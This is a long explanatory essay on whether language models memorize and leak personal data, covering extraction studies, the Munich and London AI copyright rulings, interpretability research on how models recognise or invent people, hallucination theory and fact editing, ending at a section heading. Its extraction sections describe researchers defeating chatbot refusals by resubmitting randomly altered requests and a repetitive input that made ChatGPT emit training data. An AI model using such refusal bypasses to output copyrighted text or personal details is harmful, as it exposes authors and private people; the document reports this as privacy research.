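Carlini and colleagues carried out the first large extraction study in 2021, on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. They had the model generate hundreds of thousands of texts, picked out 1,800 that looked memorized, and confirmed that 604 of them were distinct passages from the training data. Of these, 46 (about 8%) named individuals outside news reports and 32 (about 5%) contained contact details such as telephone numbers. Some of the passages appeared in only one training document.

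In 2023 Nasr and colleagues tested ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to behave as an assistant rather than continue web text. A simple repetitive input made the model stop behaving as an assistant and output training data. For about 200 dollars, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, and about 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorized personal details. The Hamburg regulator disputed the true cost of this attack.

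Both studies are dated, and neither measures the risk to a particular person. The researchers collected whatever text the models produced and counted how much of it was personal. Someone who wants to know whether a model will disclose Anna Berg's telephone number needs to know how often a question about a person produces that person's number.

### Whole books from open and commercial models

Later work focused on books, partly because of copyright lawsuits and partly because a book supplies thousands of passages with a known text. Cooper and colleagues (2025) studied open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so researchers can calculate P(s | p) directly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was at least 50% likely to reproduce 50-token excerpts covering 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. To reach that threshold, a model must give the correct token an average probability of about 98.6% across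 all 50 tokens. As Ahmed and colleagues recount, the same model also produced entire memorized books, nearly word for word, from a short opening.

Companies add safeguards to the chatbots they sell, including training to refuse such requests and filters on the answers. Ahmed and colleagues tested four of these commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a sentence or two from the start of a book, asked for the continuation and, if the model complied, kept asking for more. Where a model refused, they repeated the request with random alterations until it gave way. They counted only long stretches of nearly identical text. The results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

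| Model (company) | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | none | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | none | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The figures come from single runs with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the companies. The researchers also chose mostly books that Llama was known to have memorized. Even so, most of their experiments on eleven books in copyright recovered 10% of the text or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, produced almost all of two of those books and two older books that are out of copyright.

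The results weaken the argument that extraction always takes a skilled attack, since two of the four models complied with a plain request. They also show the limits of safeguards that leave the weights unchanged. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, but that does not show whether the remaining chapters are in its weights. The researchers told all four companies in September 2025, and the method still worked on some of the systems when they checked in December.

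### Email addresses and telephone numbers

Contact details are a harder test, because few of them appear on as many pages as Harry Potter. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, collected names, email addresses and telephone numbers in 32 languages from a public set of web text, then tested three models trained on that text. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address or telephone number in the original document.

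The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the telephone numbers correctly. The smallest, with 560 million, managed 0.23% and 0.03%. The researchers then asked how much of each answer the prompt had given away. They measured this overlap as

c = (longest string shared by prompt and answer) ÷ (length of the answer)

If the text before a ten-digit telephone number includes a fax number with the same first nine digits, the overlap, c, is 0.9, and only one digit is left to predict. Overlap averaged 0.90 for the email addresses that the largest model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. The success rate was close to zero for addresses with an overlap below 0.5. When the prompt supplied only associated details such as the person's name, the model produced 0.06% of the email addresses and fewer than 0.01% of the telephone numbers. General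 requests for lists of addresses or numbers also yielded very few real ones in about 328 million tokens of generated text.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated the risk by counting guesses as memorized data. Their conclusion is convincing for contact details, because an email address of the form first name, dot, surname is easy to guess when the prompt contains the name and the employer's domain. But the models were small by current standards, the success rates came from greedy decoding, and the study did not cover biographical facts such as a person's job or criminal record. A correct guess can also do as much harm as memorized data, and the European board's test for anonymous models covers both.

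The risk may be higher when a company fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on the company's own records. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often researchers could recover personal details varied significantly across seven languages, even with the same training data. Larger models revealed more personal details even before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number for models with 8 to 12 billion weights.

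### How much a model can hold

A common argument for the generation view is that a model is far too small to contain its training text. The arithmetic is simple. Morris and colleagues (2025) estimate that a GPT-style model can store about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model could reproduce a string only by storing it. For a model with eight billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens of about four bytes each:

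Capacity: 8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

Training text: 15 trillion × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes

The text is almost 17,000 times larger than the capacity. Even compressed to one bit per character, it would take up 7.5 terabytes, about 2,000 times the capacity, so the model must lose nearly all of the wording.

This rules out storing all of the training text, but not any particular part of it. A novel of 77,000 words takes less than half a megabyte, so 3.6 gigabytes has room for about 8,000 of them. Facts about people take even less space. Specifying one of the roughly 29,000 possible birth dates in the last 80 years takes 15 bits, and specifying which of eight billion people it belongs to takes another 33. At 48 bits each, 3.6 gigabytes could hold the birth dates of 600 million people. No real model does anything like this, because the same weights must also hold grammar,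 general knowledge and everything else. But the limit on capacity is much weaker for birth dates than for books.

What a model keeps from its training data depends mainly on repetition. The experts in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a case in London's High Court of Justice, explained why in a technical summary that both sides accepted and the judge quoted. One training example changes the weights only a little, and other examples may push them in a different direction. When many examples push the weights the same way, the changes add up. The summary concerned an image model, but developers train language models by the same basic method.

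A model that hasn't learned someone's birth date needs about 15 bits to predict it, while one that has learned it needs almost none. Learning a date that appears a million times in the training text therefore saves about 15 million bits, while learning Anna Berg's, which appears twice, saves about 30. This is a simplification, since training never adds up these savings in advance, but it shows why the weights hold Donald Trump's birthday and probably not Anna Berg's.

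Factors other than repetition also affect memorization. Nolte and colleagues cite evidence that larger models memorize more and that longer prompts draw out more memorized text. The experts in London listed both duplicates and unusual examples that fit no other pattern as causes. In the fine-tuning study, personal details in document headers were among the most frequent text in the data, but the model did not memorize them unless the developer made each training step ten times stronger. This was apparently because they were not needed for the task. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which, among similar languages, those with less training text showed more memorization. If this extends to personal details, a private person in a small language community may be more exposed than the averages for English suggest.

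Nolte and colleagues use an estimate that models memorize 0.1 to 10 percent of their training text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* describes the results behind this estimate as specific to the models, data and extraction methods tested, so the average is less reliable than it may seem. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the capacity calculation. Even the low end, 0.1 percent of 60 terabytes, is 60 gigabytes, nearly 17 times what the eight-billion-weight model could hold. Both figures can be right for such a model only if much of the memorized text consists of repeated passages, which the model stores once and the estimate counts every time.

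Anna Berg could learn little from even an accurate average. A rate of 1% could mean that the model retains 1% of what the web contains about each person, or that it retains everything about one person in a hundred and nothing about the rest. The results for books were closer to the second case, with a few titles almost complete and most barely present. Roccia's *A view from Brussels* reports that, in the 2025 consultation, Germany's federal data protection commissioner asked for methods to determine whether a model contains data about a specific individual, and considered complete anonymization of models generally not reliably possible.

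### Munich: lyrics in the model are copies

GEMA, the German society that manages music authors' rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach. OpenAI relied on the generation view, arguing that GPT-4 and GPT-4o store no specific texts and reflect only statistical patterns, according to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*.

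On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled largely for GEMA. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that simple questions had been enough to obtain large parts of the lyrics verbatim. According to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that the models "reproducibly contained" the lyrics, and it treated this as reproduction under copyright law. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* adds that the models gave the tokens of the memorized lyrics probabilities "often close to 100%". Coincidence is hard to believe at such probabilities, because a model that had learned only the general patterns of German pop songs would spread its probability over many possible next words.

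Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, identifies two acts of reproduction in the ruling, one in the model and one when the chatbot delivers the text to the user. OpenAI had relied on an exception in German copyright law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. The court accepted this exception for building the training data but not for memorization. The law firm CMS explains that the court considered training to have taken in the lyrics themselves, not just abstract information derived from them. The court also rejected the argument that users alone are responsible for what the chatbot writes.

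OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and the appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to the music site laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). On 31 July the Regional Court again ruled largely for GEMA, in a case against Suno, a company whose model generates music. The case concerned six songs, including "Forever Young". GEMA accused Suno of storing hits and using them so closely that the results were hard to tell from the originals, according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). Suno denied direct copying but admitted using "Forever Young" during development. That ruling is not final either.

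### London: weights that never contained a copy

On 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a claim by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main copyright claims during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images. The remaining copyright claim was about importing and distributing the model. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a company can be liable for importing an "article" that is an "infringing copy", which includes an article that would have infringed copyright if its maker had produced it in the United Kingdom.

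Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an article need not be a physical object, so an electronic copy in cloud storage can qualify. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it has at some point contained a copy. She drew on a 2004 case in which a memory chip that held copied game data for a fraction of a second counted as an infringing copy only while the data was there. In her view the weights had never contained a copy. They were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", so it did not matter that Stability's training process had used copies of photographs.

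The ruling supports the generation view less than it seems to, because Getty had conceded most of the factual question. Getty did not argue that the model stored its photographs, only that making the weights would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the United Kingdom. The judge recorded that there was no evidence that the model had memorized any Getty photograph. She also recorded the experts' agreement that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to training images, and that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some for individual examples. She heard the capacity argument too, which compared the model's 3.44 gigabytes of weights with a dataset of about 220 terabytes, one of those used in training. That ratio is consistent with the experts' description of a model that mostly generalizes and occasionally memorizes.

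In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the issue "a pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers may differ (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, High Court of Justice, 2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* that Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy in the United Kingdom even if it contains nothing recognisable, so the appeal could change the law on importing models without settling what the weights contain.

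The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. GEMA demonstrated that the models produced specific lyrics in response to simple questions, and the Munich court considered whether text that a model holds in this way is a copy. Getty did not demonstrate comparable reproduction and asked the London court to consider how the model was made. The judgments differ in tone, since the London court described weights in general terms that the Munich court would probably not accept for a memorized song. But the London court did not decide whether a British claimant would succeed by showing that a model reproduces one of its photographs on request.

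The EU Court of Justice may address chatbots' answers more than model weights. An adviser to the Court has suggested that Google could be liable for copyright-infringing responses by its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

### From lyrics to facts about people

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but anyone may use the facts. A court can compare a chatbot's answer with the printed lyrics and count the matching words, but a fact about a person has no original wording to compare. "Born on 3 May 1980" and "turned 40 in the spring of 2020" may come from the same knowledge, and both are too short for the 50-token test. Extraction studies will therefore miss much of what a model can output about people, including facts it has learned but states in new words.

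The Munich court refused the data-mining exception because it distinguished the lyrics from abstract information derived from them. In copyright law, that distinction protects a company whose model has kept only the information. It does not protect the company under the GDPR, which applies to any information relating to a person, however it is worded. A model that links Anna Berg's name to her bakery could contain personal data about her even if it contains no copy of any text about her.

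The Getty ruling therefore supports the Hamburg regulator less than it seems to. The judge decided that the weights were not a copy of a photograph, whereas the regulator needed to show that weights contain no information about a person. The ruling does support the regulator's description of training, in which a model mostly learns general patterns rather than storing individual examples. But the experts' evidence also supports the exception the regulator left out, which is that a model can memorize some examples.

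The Munich court's method of proving storage applies to facts about people better than its definition of a copy does. Getting a fact from plain questions, with very high probability, is good evidence that a model holds it, and Trump's birthday meets both tests. Anna Berg can use the same method if she avoids the mistakes that Luo and colleagues found in earlier studies. When she varies the wording of her question, as VISCHER proposes, she should leave out the bakery and ask the same questions about several invented names. If a bakery comes up only in the answers about her, the model has probably learned something about her, but if half of the invented women are bakers too, it is guessing.

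Neither ruling helps much with false statements. A model may reproducibly make the same false accusation, but if no training text contained the accusation, the output is not a copy of anything. The closest issue in the Munich case was a claim that the chatbot had attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters, violating their personality rights, which protect reputation and identity in German law. The court dismissed that claim but upheld the copyright claims over the accurate lyrics, as Taylor Wessing notes.

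The remedy in the Munich ruling, however, goes further than anything the Hamburg regulator would have allowed. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. An output filter would keep the lyrics from users but leave them in the weights, and the court had found that storing them there was itself an infringement. If a court applied the same reasoning to accurate personal data in a model, a company with no lawful basis for keeping the data could not satisfy an erasure request with a filter alone.

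## Experiments on how models recall, recognise and invent people

GEMA could prove its case by showing that OpenAI's models reproduced its lyrics. Facts about people need a different kind of proof, because a model can reproduce a sentence about someone and still fail to answer a question about them. It can also give a fluent answer about someone its training text never mentioned. Researchers have studied both problems by training models on invented people and by measuring what happens inside a model when it processes a famous or obscure name.

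### Reciting a biography without being able to use it

If a chatbot gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace correctly, nobody can tell whether it learned the fact from a biography or from a quiz that asked the same question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people. Each had a unique name, and a program chose a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. The employer determined the city of work. The program then turned these six facts into a six-sentence biography. Anya Briar Forger, for instance, was born on 2 October 1996, spent her early years in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

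The researchers trained small models from scratch on only these biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The training data included a biography of everyone in the test but no questions about them, so any success beyond guesswork had to come from the biographies.

| Biographies in the training text | Questions answered correctly |
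|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| Five per person, reworded, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| One per person, repeated with its sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five per person, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

When trained on one biography per person, the models learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time as they processed a biography. Yet they could not answer questions about the facts. A larger model that had gone through every biography 1,350 times could not answer them either.

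To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read a person's details from the model's internal numbers at different points in the biography. After training on single biographies, the classifier could name the employer in only about 2% of cases until the word just before the employer's name, when its accuracy jumped to 100%. The model had tied the employer to the whole run of preceding facts and not to the person:

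P("Meta" | name, birth date, birth city, university, subject) ≈ 1

P("Meta" | name) ≈ chance

After the model was trained on reworded and shuffled biographies, the classifier could identify all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared. Because the wording and order varied, the name was the only reliable clue to the facts.

A database would have returned Anya's employer from a single entry, whatever the order of its fields, so four more copies would have added nothing. In the 9.7% case, the storage view is right that the model stored the wording of Anya's biography, but ordinary questions cannot retrieve the facts in it. Someone could still get her employer by typing in the rest of her biography, much as extraction researchers do, but they would already have most of the information.

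This protects private people less than it seems to. When the training text included questions and answers about half of the people from the start, the models answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly after one biography each. Rewording the biographies of some people, whom the researchers called celebrities, also improved the answers about everyone else. Real training text contains many questions and answers and a lot of writing about celebrities, so a single page about Anna Berg's bakery may be enough for a model to learn where she works.

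The models were small and trained on artificial biographies, but some evidence suggests that the results also apply to large models. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which reuses the design, cites earlier work showing that small models trained on these biographies store and use facts in a similar way to large ones.

### Facts that work in one direction

Rewording does not help if the name always comes first. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used 30 facts for each word order and gave each fact in 30 wordings that kept the same order.

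When the training text gave the description before the name, the model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the text gave the name first, the model scored 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. The 50% score is lower partly because answers had to match exactly, and a description is harder to match than a name. In the reverse test, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one, so training had raised P(description | name) without raising P(name | description).

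A database that links Daphne Barrington to her film can be searched by her name or by the film's title. A model can also reverse a fact that is in its input, so the reversal problem affects recall from weights but not answers based on retrieved text.

The researchers also tested for the effect using real people. When asked to name a parent of each of 1,000 actors and other celebrities, GPT-4 succeeded 79% of the time. When given the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though the researchers asked ten times and counted one correct answer as success. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. This test is weaker than the one with invented people because the researchers could not see GPT-4's training text. OpenAI may also have trained the model to withhold details about private individuals, but the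 versions of Meta's Llama models that the researchers tested had no such training and showed the same gap.

The reversal curse depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80% on a task where Llama scored zero, and that a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues at Meta trained models on text in both normal and reversed word order, which also greatly improved their performance on reversed questions.

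Questioning a model about a person can miss what it holds about them, because the answer may depend on the direction of the question. Nolte and colleagues suggested answering an access request by questioning the model about the person who made it. If Mary Lee Pfeiffer had made such a request, a company that did this with GPT-4 might have found nothing, although the model readily produced her name when asked about her son. Likewise, asking what Anna Berg was convicted of does not test whether the model will name her when asked which local baker was convicted of fraud.

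### What a familiar name changes

Both experiments concerned facts the models had encountered in training. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a difference inside a model between names it could answer questions about and names it could not. They asked Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details about it right, and unknown if it got every detail wrong.

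The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second program that breaks the list of numbers representing a token into a few components from a very large set. Researchers can often describe these components in words. One component was active for names like Michael Jordan and LeBron James. Another was active for the invented player Wilson Brown and for the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two components distinguished the film "12 Angry Men" from "20 Angry Men".

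The researchers then changed the components to see whether this affected the answers. When they strengthened the "unknown" component, the chat version of the smaller model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed that component from the weights, the model declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss.

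The "unknown" component also weakened the step in which the model uses the name to find a detail. So a recalled fact and an invented one can look the same while the calculations behind them differ. This counts against the strongest version of the generation view, that a model composes every statement about a person in the same way.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. When they gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation with an assistant, it completed the sentence with "pickleball". When asked in a conversation which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

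In a conversation, a group of components that leads to an apology is active by default, and an unfamiliar name strengthens it. A familiar name activates other components that suppress the apology, which leaves the model free to answer. The researchers tested this by strengthening or weakening these "known answer" components for four names:

| Name in the question | Normal answer | Answer after the change |
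|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan, basketball player | Basketball | With the components weakened, sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Batkin, unknown to the model | An apology | With the components strengthened, an apparently random sport, including chess |
| Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors | An apology, with no paper named | With the components strengthened, an invented answer |
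| Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher | A famous paper that he did not write | With the components weakened substantially, an apology |

The Karpathy answer is the most relevant to false statements about real people because the model got it wrong without any interference. The model had learned that he works on deep learning, so his name partly activated the "known answer" components, although the model did not have the title of a paper he wrote. This suppressed the apology, and the model named a well-known paper in his field. The same could happen to a local politician or a doctor with a modest public profile if the model has learned little more than their name and occupation, while an entirely unknown person may be at less risk.

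Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that the altered model "quite consistently" produced the answer that Batkin plays chess. An invented answer can therefore be stable, which is another problem for VISCHER's test for stored facts.

Both studies leave much unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method satisfactorily explains only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they say their examples prove that a mechanism exists, not that it is common. They had to make large changes to the components to get an effect. Strengthening the "unfamiliar name" components did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, so these components are only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues reproduced their main results in Llama 3.1, but the effects were weaker there and in the larger Gemma model than in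 the small Gemma model.

The evidence about people is also more limited than it appears, because basketball players were the only people among Ferrando's four categories. In a separate test, the team found a signal that an answer was about to be wrong. The signal ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team left the players out of this test because the small chat model declined almost every question about them. A company could not rely on such a signal to block false statements about named people. Asking the model directly is no more reliable, since Gemma tended to answer "yes" when asked if it was sure that it knew an unknown name.

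The kind of question matters as well as the name. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four assistant models 15 types of question about invented subjects, such as which instrument a musician played. For some types, a model uses roughly the same simple calculation every time to get from the subject to the answer, and that calculation will produce an answer for any name. The simpler the calculation, the more often the models invented an answer instead of declining (correlations between 0.58 and 0.84). Lu and colleagues call this suggestive and do not claim to have shown the cause. If they are right, a model might decline to name Anna Berg's employer but invent her profession in the same conversation.

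### Why a model guesses a birthday

The apology that Claude gives by default comes from later training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why a model invents facts before that training and often still does so afterwards. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, completed in 2001. Each gave a different wrong title. ChatGPT dated the dissertation to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon, DeepSeek to 2005 at Harvard and Llama to 2007 at MIT.

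The argument concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants. Suppose the training text contains 100 statements of somebody's birthday. Eighty give Einstein's, and the other 20 give the birthdays of 20 private people, once each. The singleton rate, which is the share of statements that are about a person who appears only once, is 20%. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about somebody new, which here is about one in five.

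A model has no basis for predicting an unfamiliar person's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern and only one of 365 dates is correct. A model that predicts text well will still mention unfamiliar people's birthdays about as often as its training text does, so about 20% of its birthday statements will be false.

The proof compares writing a statement with judging one. Any model can act as a judge if it accepts the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its rate of wrong judgements. For a birthday that the training text never mentions, the judgement is a coin toss and is wrong half the time, so nearly every date the model writes will be wrong. For birthdays, their theorem gives a lower limit, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

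error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text. With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the limit is about 18% for 100 million statements and under 8% for one million. The limit therefore comes close to 20% only for very large training sets, which developers do use.

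The 20% is a share of statements, not of people, since 20 of the 21 people in the example appear only once. The model may still be right about those 20, because it may have memorized their birthdays. The theorem uses their number to estimate how many people are missing from the training text. The model has to guess the birthdays of the missing people, and the generation view is correct for those guesses because the weights cannot hold a date that the model never encountered.

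Kalai and Vempala published an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not account for questions or for the answer "I don't know". Later theoretical work has kept the central idea, and *Innovation* (2026) restates the 2023 result as a rule that a well-calibrated model's rate of invention roughly equals the probability of facts missing from its training text.

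The argument covers arbitrary facts that everybody has, such as birthdays, but most people have no criminal conviction, and few texts mention that they have none. A question that presupposes a conviction can lead the model to supply an offence, and the singleton rate for birthdays can't be used to estimate how often this will happen. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues note that models copy falsehoods from real training text, and a false accusation copied from a website is closer to stored data than to an invention.

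Kalai and colleagues point out that invention is not inevitable. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never invent a birthday. The theorem shows only that a model cannot avoid errors while also closely matching its training text, and companies depart from that text when they train a model as an assistant. The researchers blame the tests companies use to compare their models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost nine points, the same guess would lose almost nine points on average, so "I don't know" would be the better answer.

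This explanation weakens the claim that false statements about people are simply a property of the technology. It comes mostly from researchers at OpenAI, which has had to defend such statements. Under the GDPR's accuracy principle, a regulator could ask whether training a model to decline more questions about unfamiliar people would have been a reasonable step. The company could reply that a more cautious model would also withhold some correct answers.

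### How often models are wrong about people

In 2025, OpenAI published error rates for seven of its models in the GPT-5 system card, a document on that model's safety and performance. One test, FActScore, has a model write biographies and then checks the individual claims in them. With web browsing off, between 3.7% and 37.7% of the claims were false, depending on the model. On two companion tests, about concepts and objects, no model's error rate exceeded 10%.

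Even at the lowest rate, 3.7%, a biography with 20 claims has a 53% chance of containing at least one false claim, assuming errors occur independently. At 37.7%, an entirely correct biography would be extremely rare. The rates count a wrong graduation year the same as a false accusation, and the test does not cover answers in which the chatbot searches the web first.

Newer models know more but do not necessarily decline to answer more often. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of general knowledge, which was then the highest score on record. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave false answers to 86% (about 37% of all questions) and declined the rest (about 6% of all questions). The questions were deliberately difficult and not specifically about people, so the result shows how readily a capable model guesses, not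 how often it misdescribes someone.

Private people are the hardest group to measure, because a tester needs a reliable record to check the answers against. *PhantomBench* (2026) avoids a similar problem by asking models about concepts that do not exist, so any description is an invention. The models behaved much as they did with rare concepts, and earlier studies had found that models invent more about a subject the less often it appears in their training text. The FActScore biographies cover people who have Wikipedia articles, so the rate of invention measured on them probably understates the rate for people like Anna Berg.

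People like her are also likely to make most of the complaints. According to *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025), Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove links from its search results under the EU's right to be forgotten, and 84% come from private individuals. If requests to chatbot companies follow the same pattern, a low error rate for biographies of well-known people is weak evidence that a company is meeting its duty of accuracy to the people most likely to complain.

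## Experiments on editing or deleting a fact about a person

People may want a company to correct a false answer its model gives about them, or to remove a home address the model gives out. To do either by editing the weights, the company has to find the information there and change it without damaging anything else. Researchers have tested both steps, first on single facts and then on everything a model has learned about a person.

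### Tracing a fact through the model

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has an internal state, a list of numbers that the next layer updates in two steps. First, an attention step copies information from earlier tokens. Then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's numbers separately. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, has 48 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 480 states, any of which could affect the answer.

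Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find out which states matter. Take the sentence "Pierre Curie's area of work is", which a model should complete with "physics". The method has three steps:

1. Run the model normally, save every state and note the probability of "physics".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Pierre Curie". The model has lost most of the information about whom the sentence concerns, so the probability of "physics" falls.
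3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace one state with the version saved from the normal run. If the probability recovers, that state carried information on which the answer depends. Then do the same for every other state.

The importance of a state h is therefore:

effect(h) = P("physics" | noisy name, h restored) − P("physics" | noisy name)

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state in the 15th layer, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. At that token, the contribution of the MLPs peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the whole name, and that attention in later layers copies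 those facts to the end of the sentence.

### Rewriting one fact

To test this explanation, the researchers tried to change facts by altering a middle-layer MLP. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one matrix of weights, W, as a store of key-value pairs. The key k is a list of numbers that the layer computes from the name, and the value v is the list that the matrix returns for it, so W k = v. In one demonstration, they made GPT-2 XL state that Pierre Curie worked in medicine:

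- For the key, ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Pierre Curie" and averages the results (k\*).
- For the value, it searches for a list of numbers (v\*) that makes the model answer "medicine" but changes its continuation of "Pierre Curie is a" as little as possible.
- It then changes the matrix so that the new key returns the new value:

W′ = W + (v\* − W k\*) (C⁻¹ k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹ k\*)ᵀ k\*)

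Multiplying both sides by k\* gives W′ k\* = v\*, as intended. The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer computes for ordinary Wikipedia text, and including it reduces the edit's effect on keys that other subjects use. In GPT-2 XL, W has about ten million weights, but the edit adds the product of one column of 1,600 numbers and one row of 6,400.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false statements, one at a time. In GPT-J, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% of cases when they reworded the question. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model favoured the right answer in 83.0% of cases before the edit and 78.9% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new statement changed the target just as reliably, but the model then favoured the right answer for only 10.3% of the similar subjects.

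### What an edit disturbs and what it misses

The edited model also generated claims that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. Nobody had inserted these claims, which fit a career in medicine. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will produce plausible new claims that are probably false. If a company changed Anna Berg's occupation from baker to accountant, the model might likewise make up an employer for her.

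Other facts should change with an edit but do not. A ROME edit works in only one direction, so a question that gives the description and asks for the name needs a separate edit. This matches the reversal curse. Rewording can also defeat an edit. Nolte and colleagues edited GPT-J with a later method that spreads the change over several layers, and the model still named Trump as president when the prompt was reworded.

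Editing a fact about one person can also change what the model says about others. After two competing methods changed Curie's profession, the model described Robert Millikan, an unrelated physicist, as a medical scientist, and one version said he had attended medical school. ROME did not change the model's description of Millikan, including its original mistake of calling him an astronomer. A company that corrects one person's data with an imprecise method could therefore create inaccurate data about someone else without noticing.

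An invented conviction is harder to edit than a wrong profession, because ROME replaces one answer with another and Anna Berg has committed no offence that could be inserted as the correct answer. If the model made up the conviction because it had learned nothing about her, there is also no link to replace. An edit would add a link between her name and whatever answer the company chose, and the weights might then hold personal data about her for the first time.

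### Whether a fact has an address

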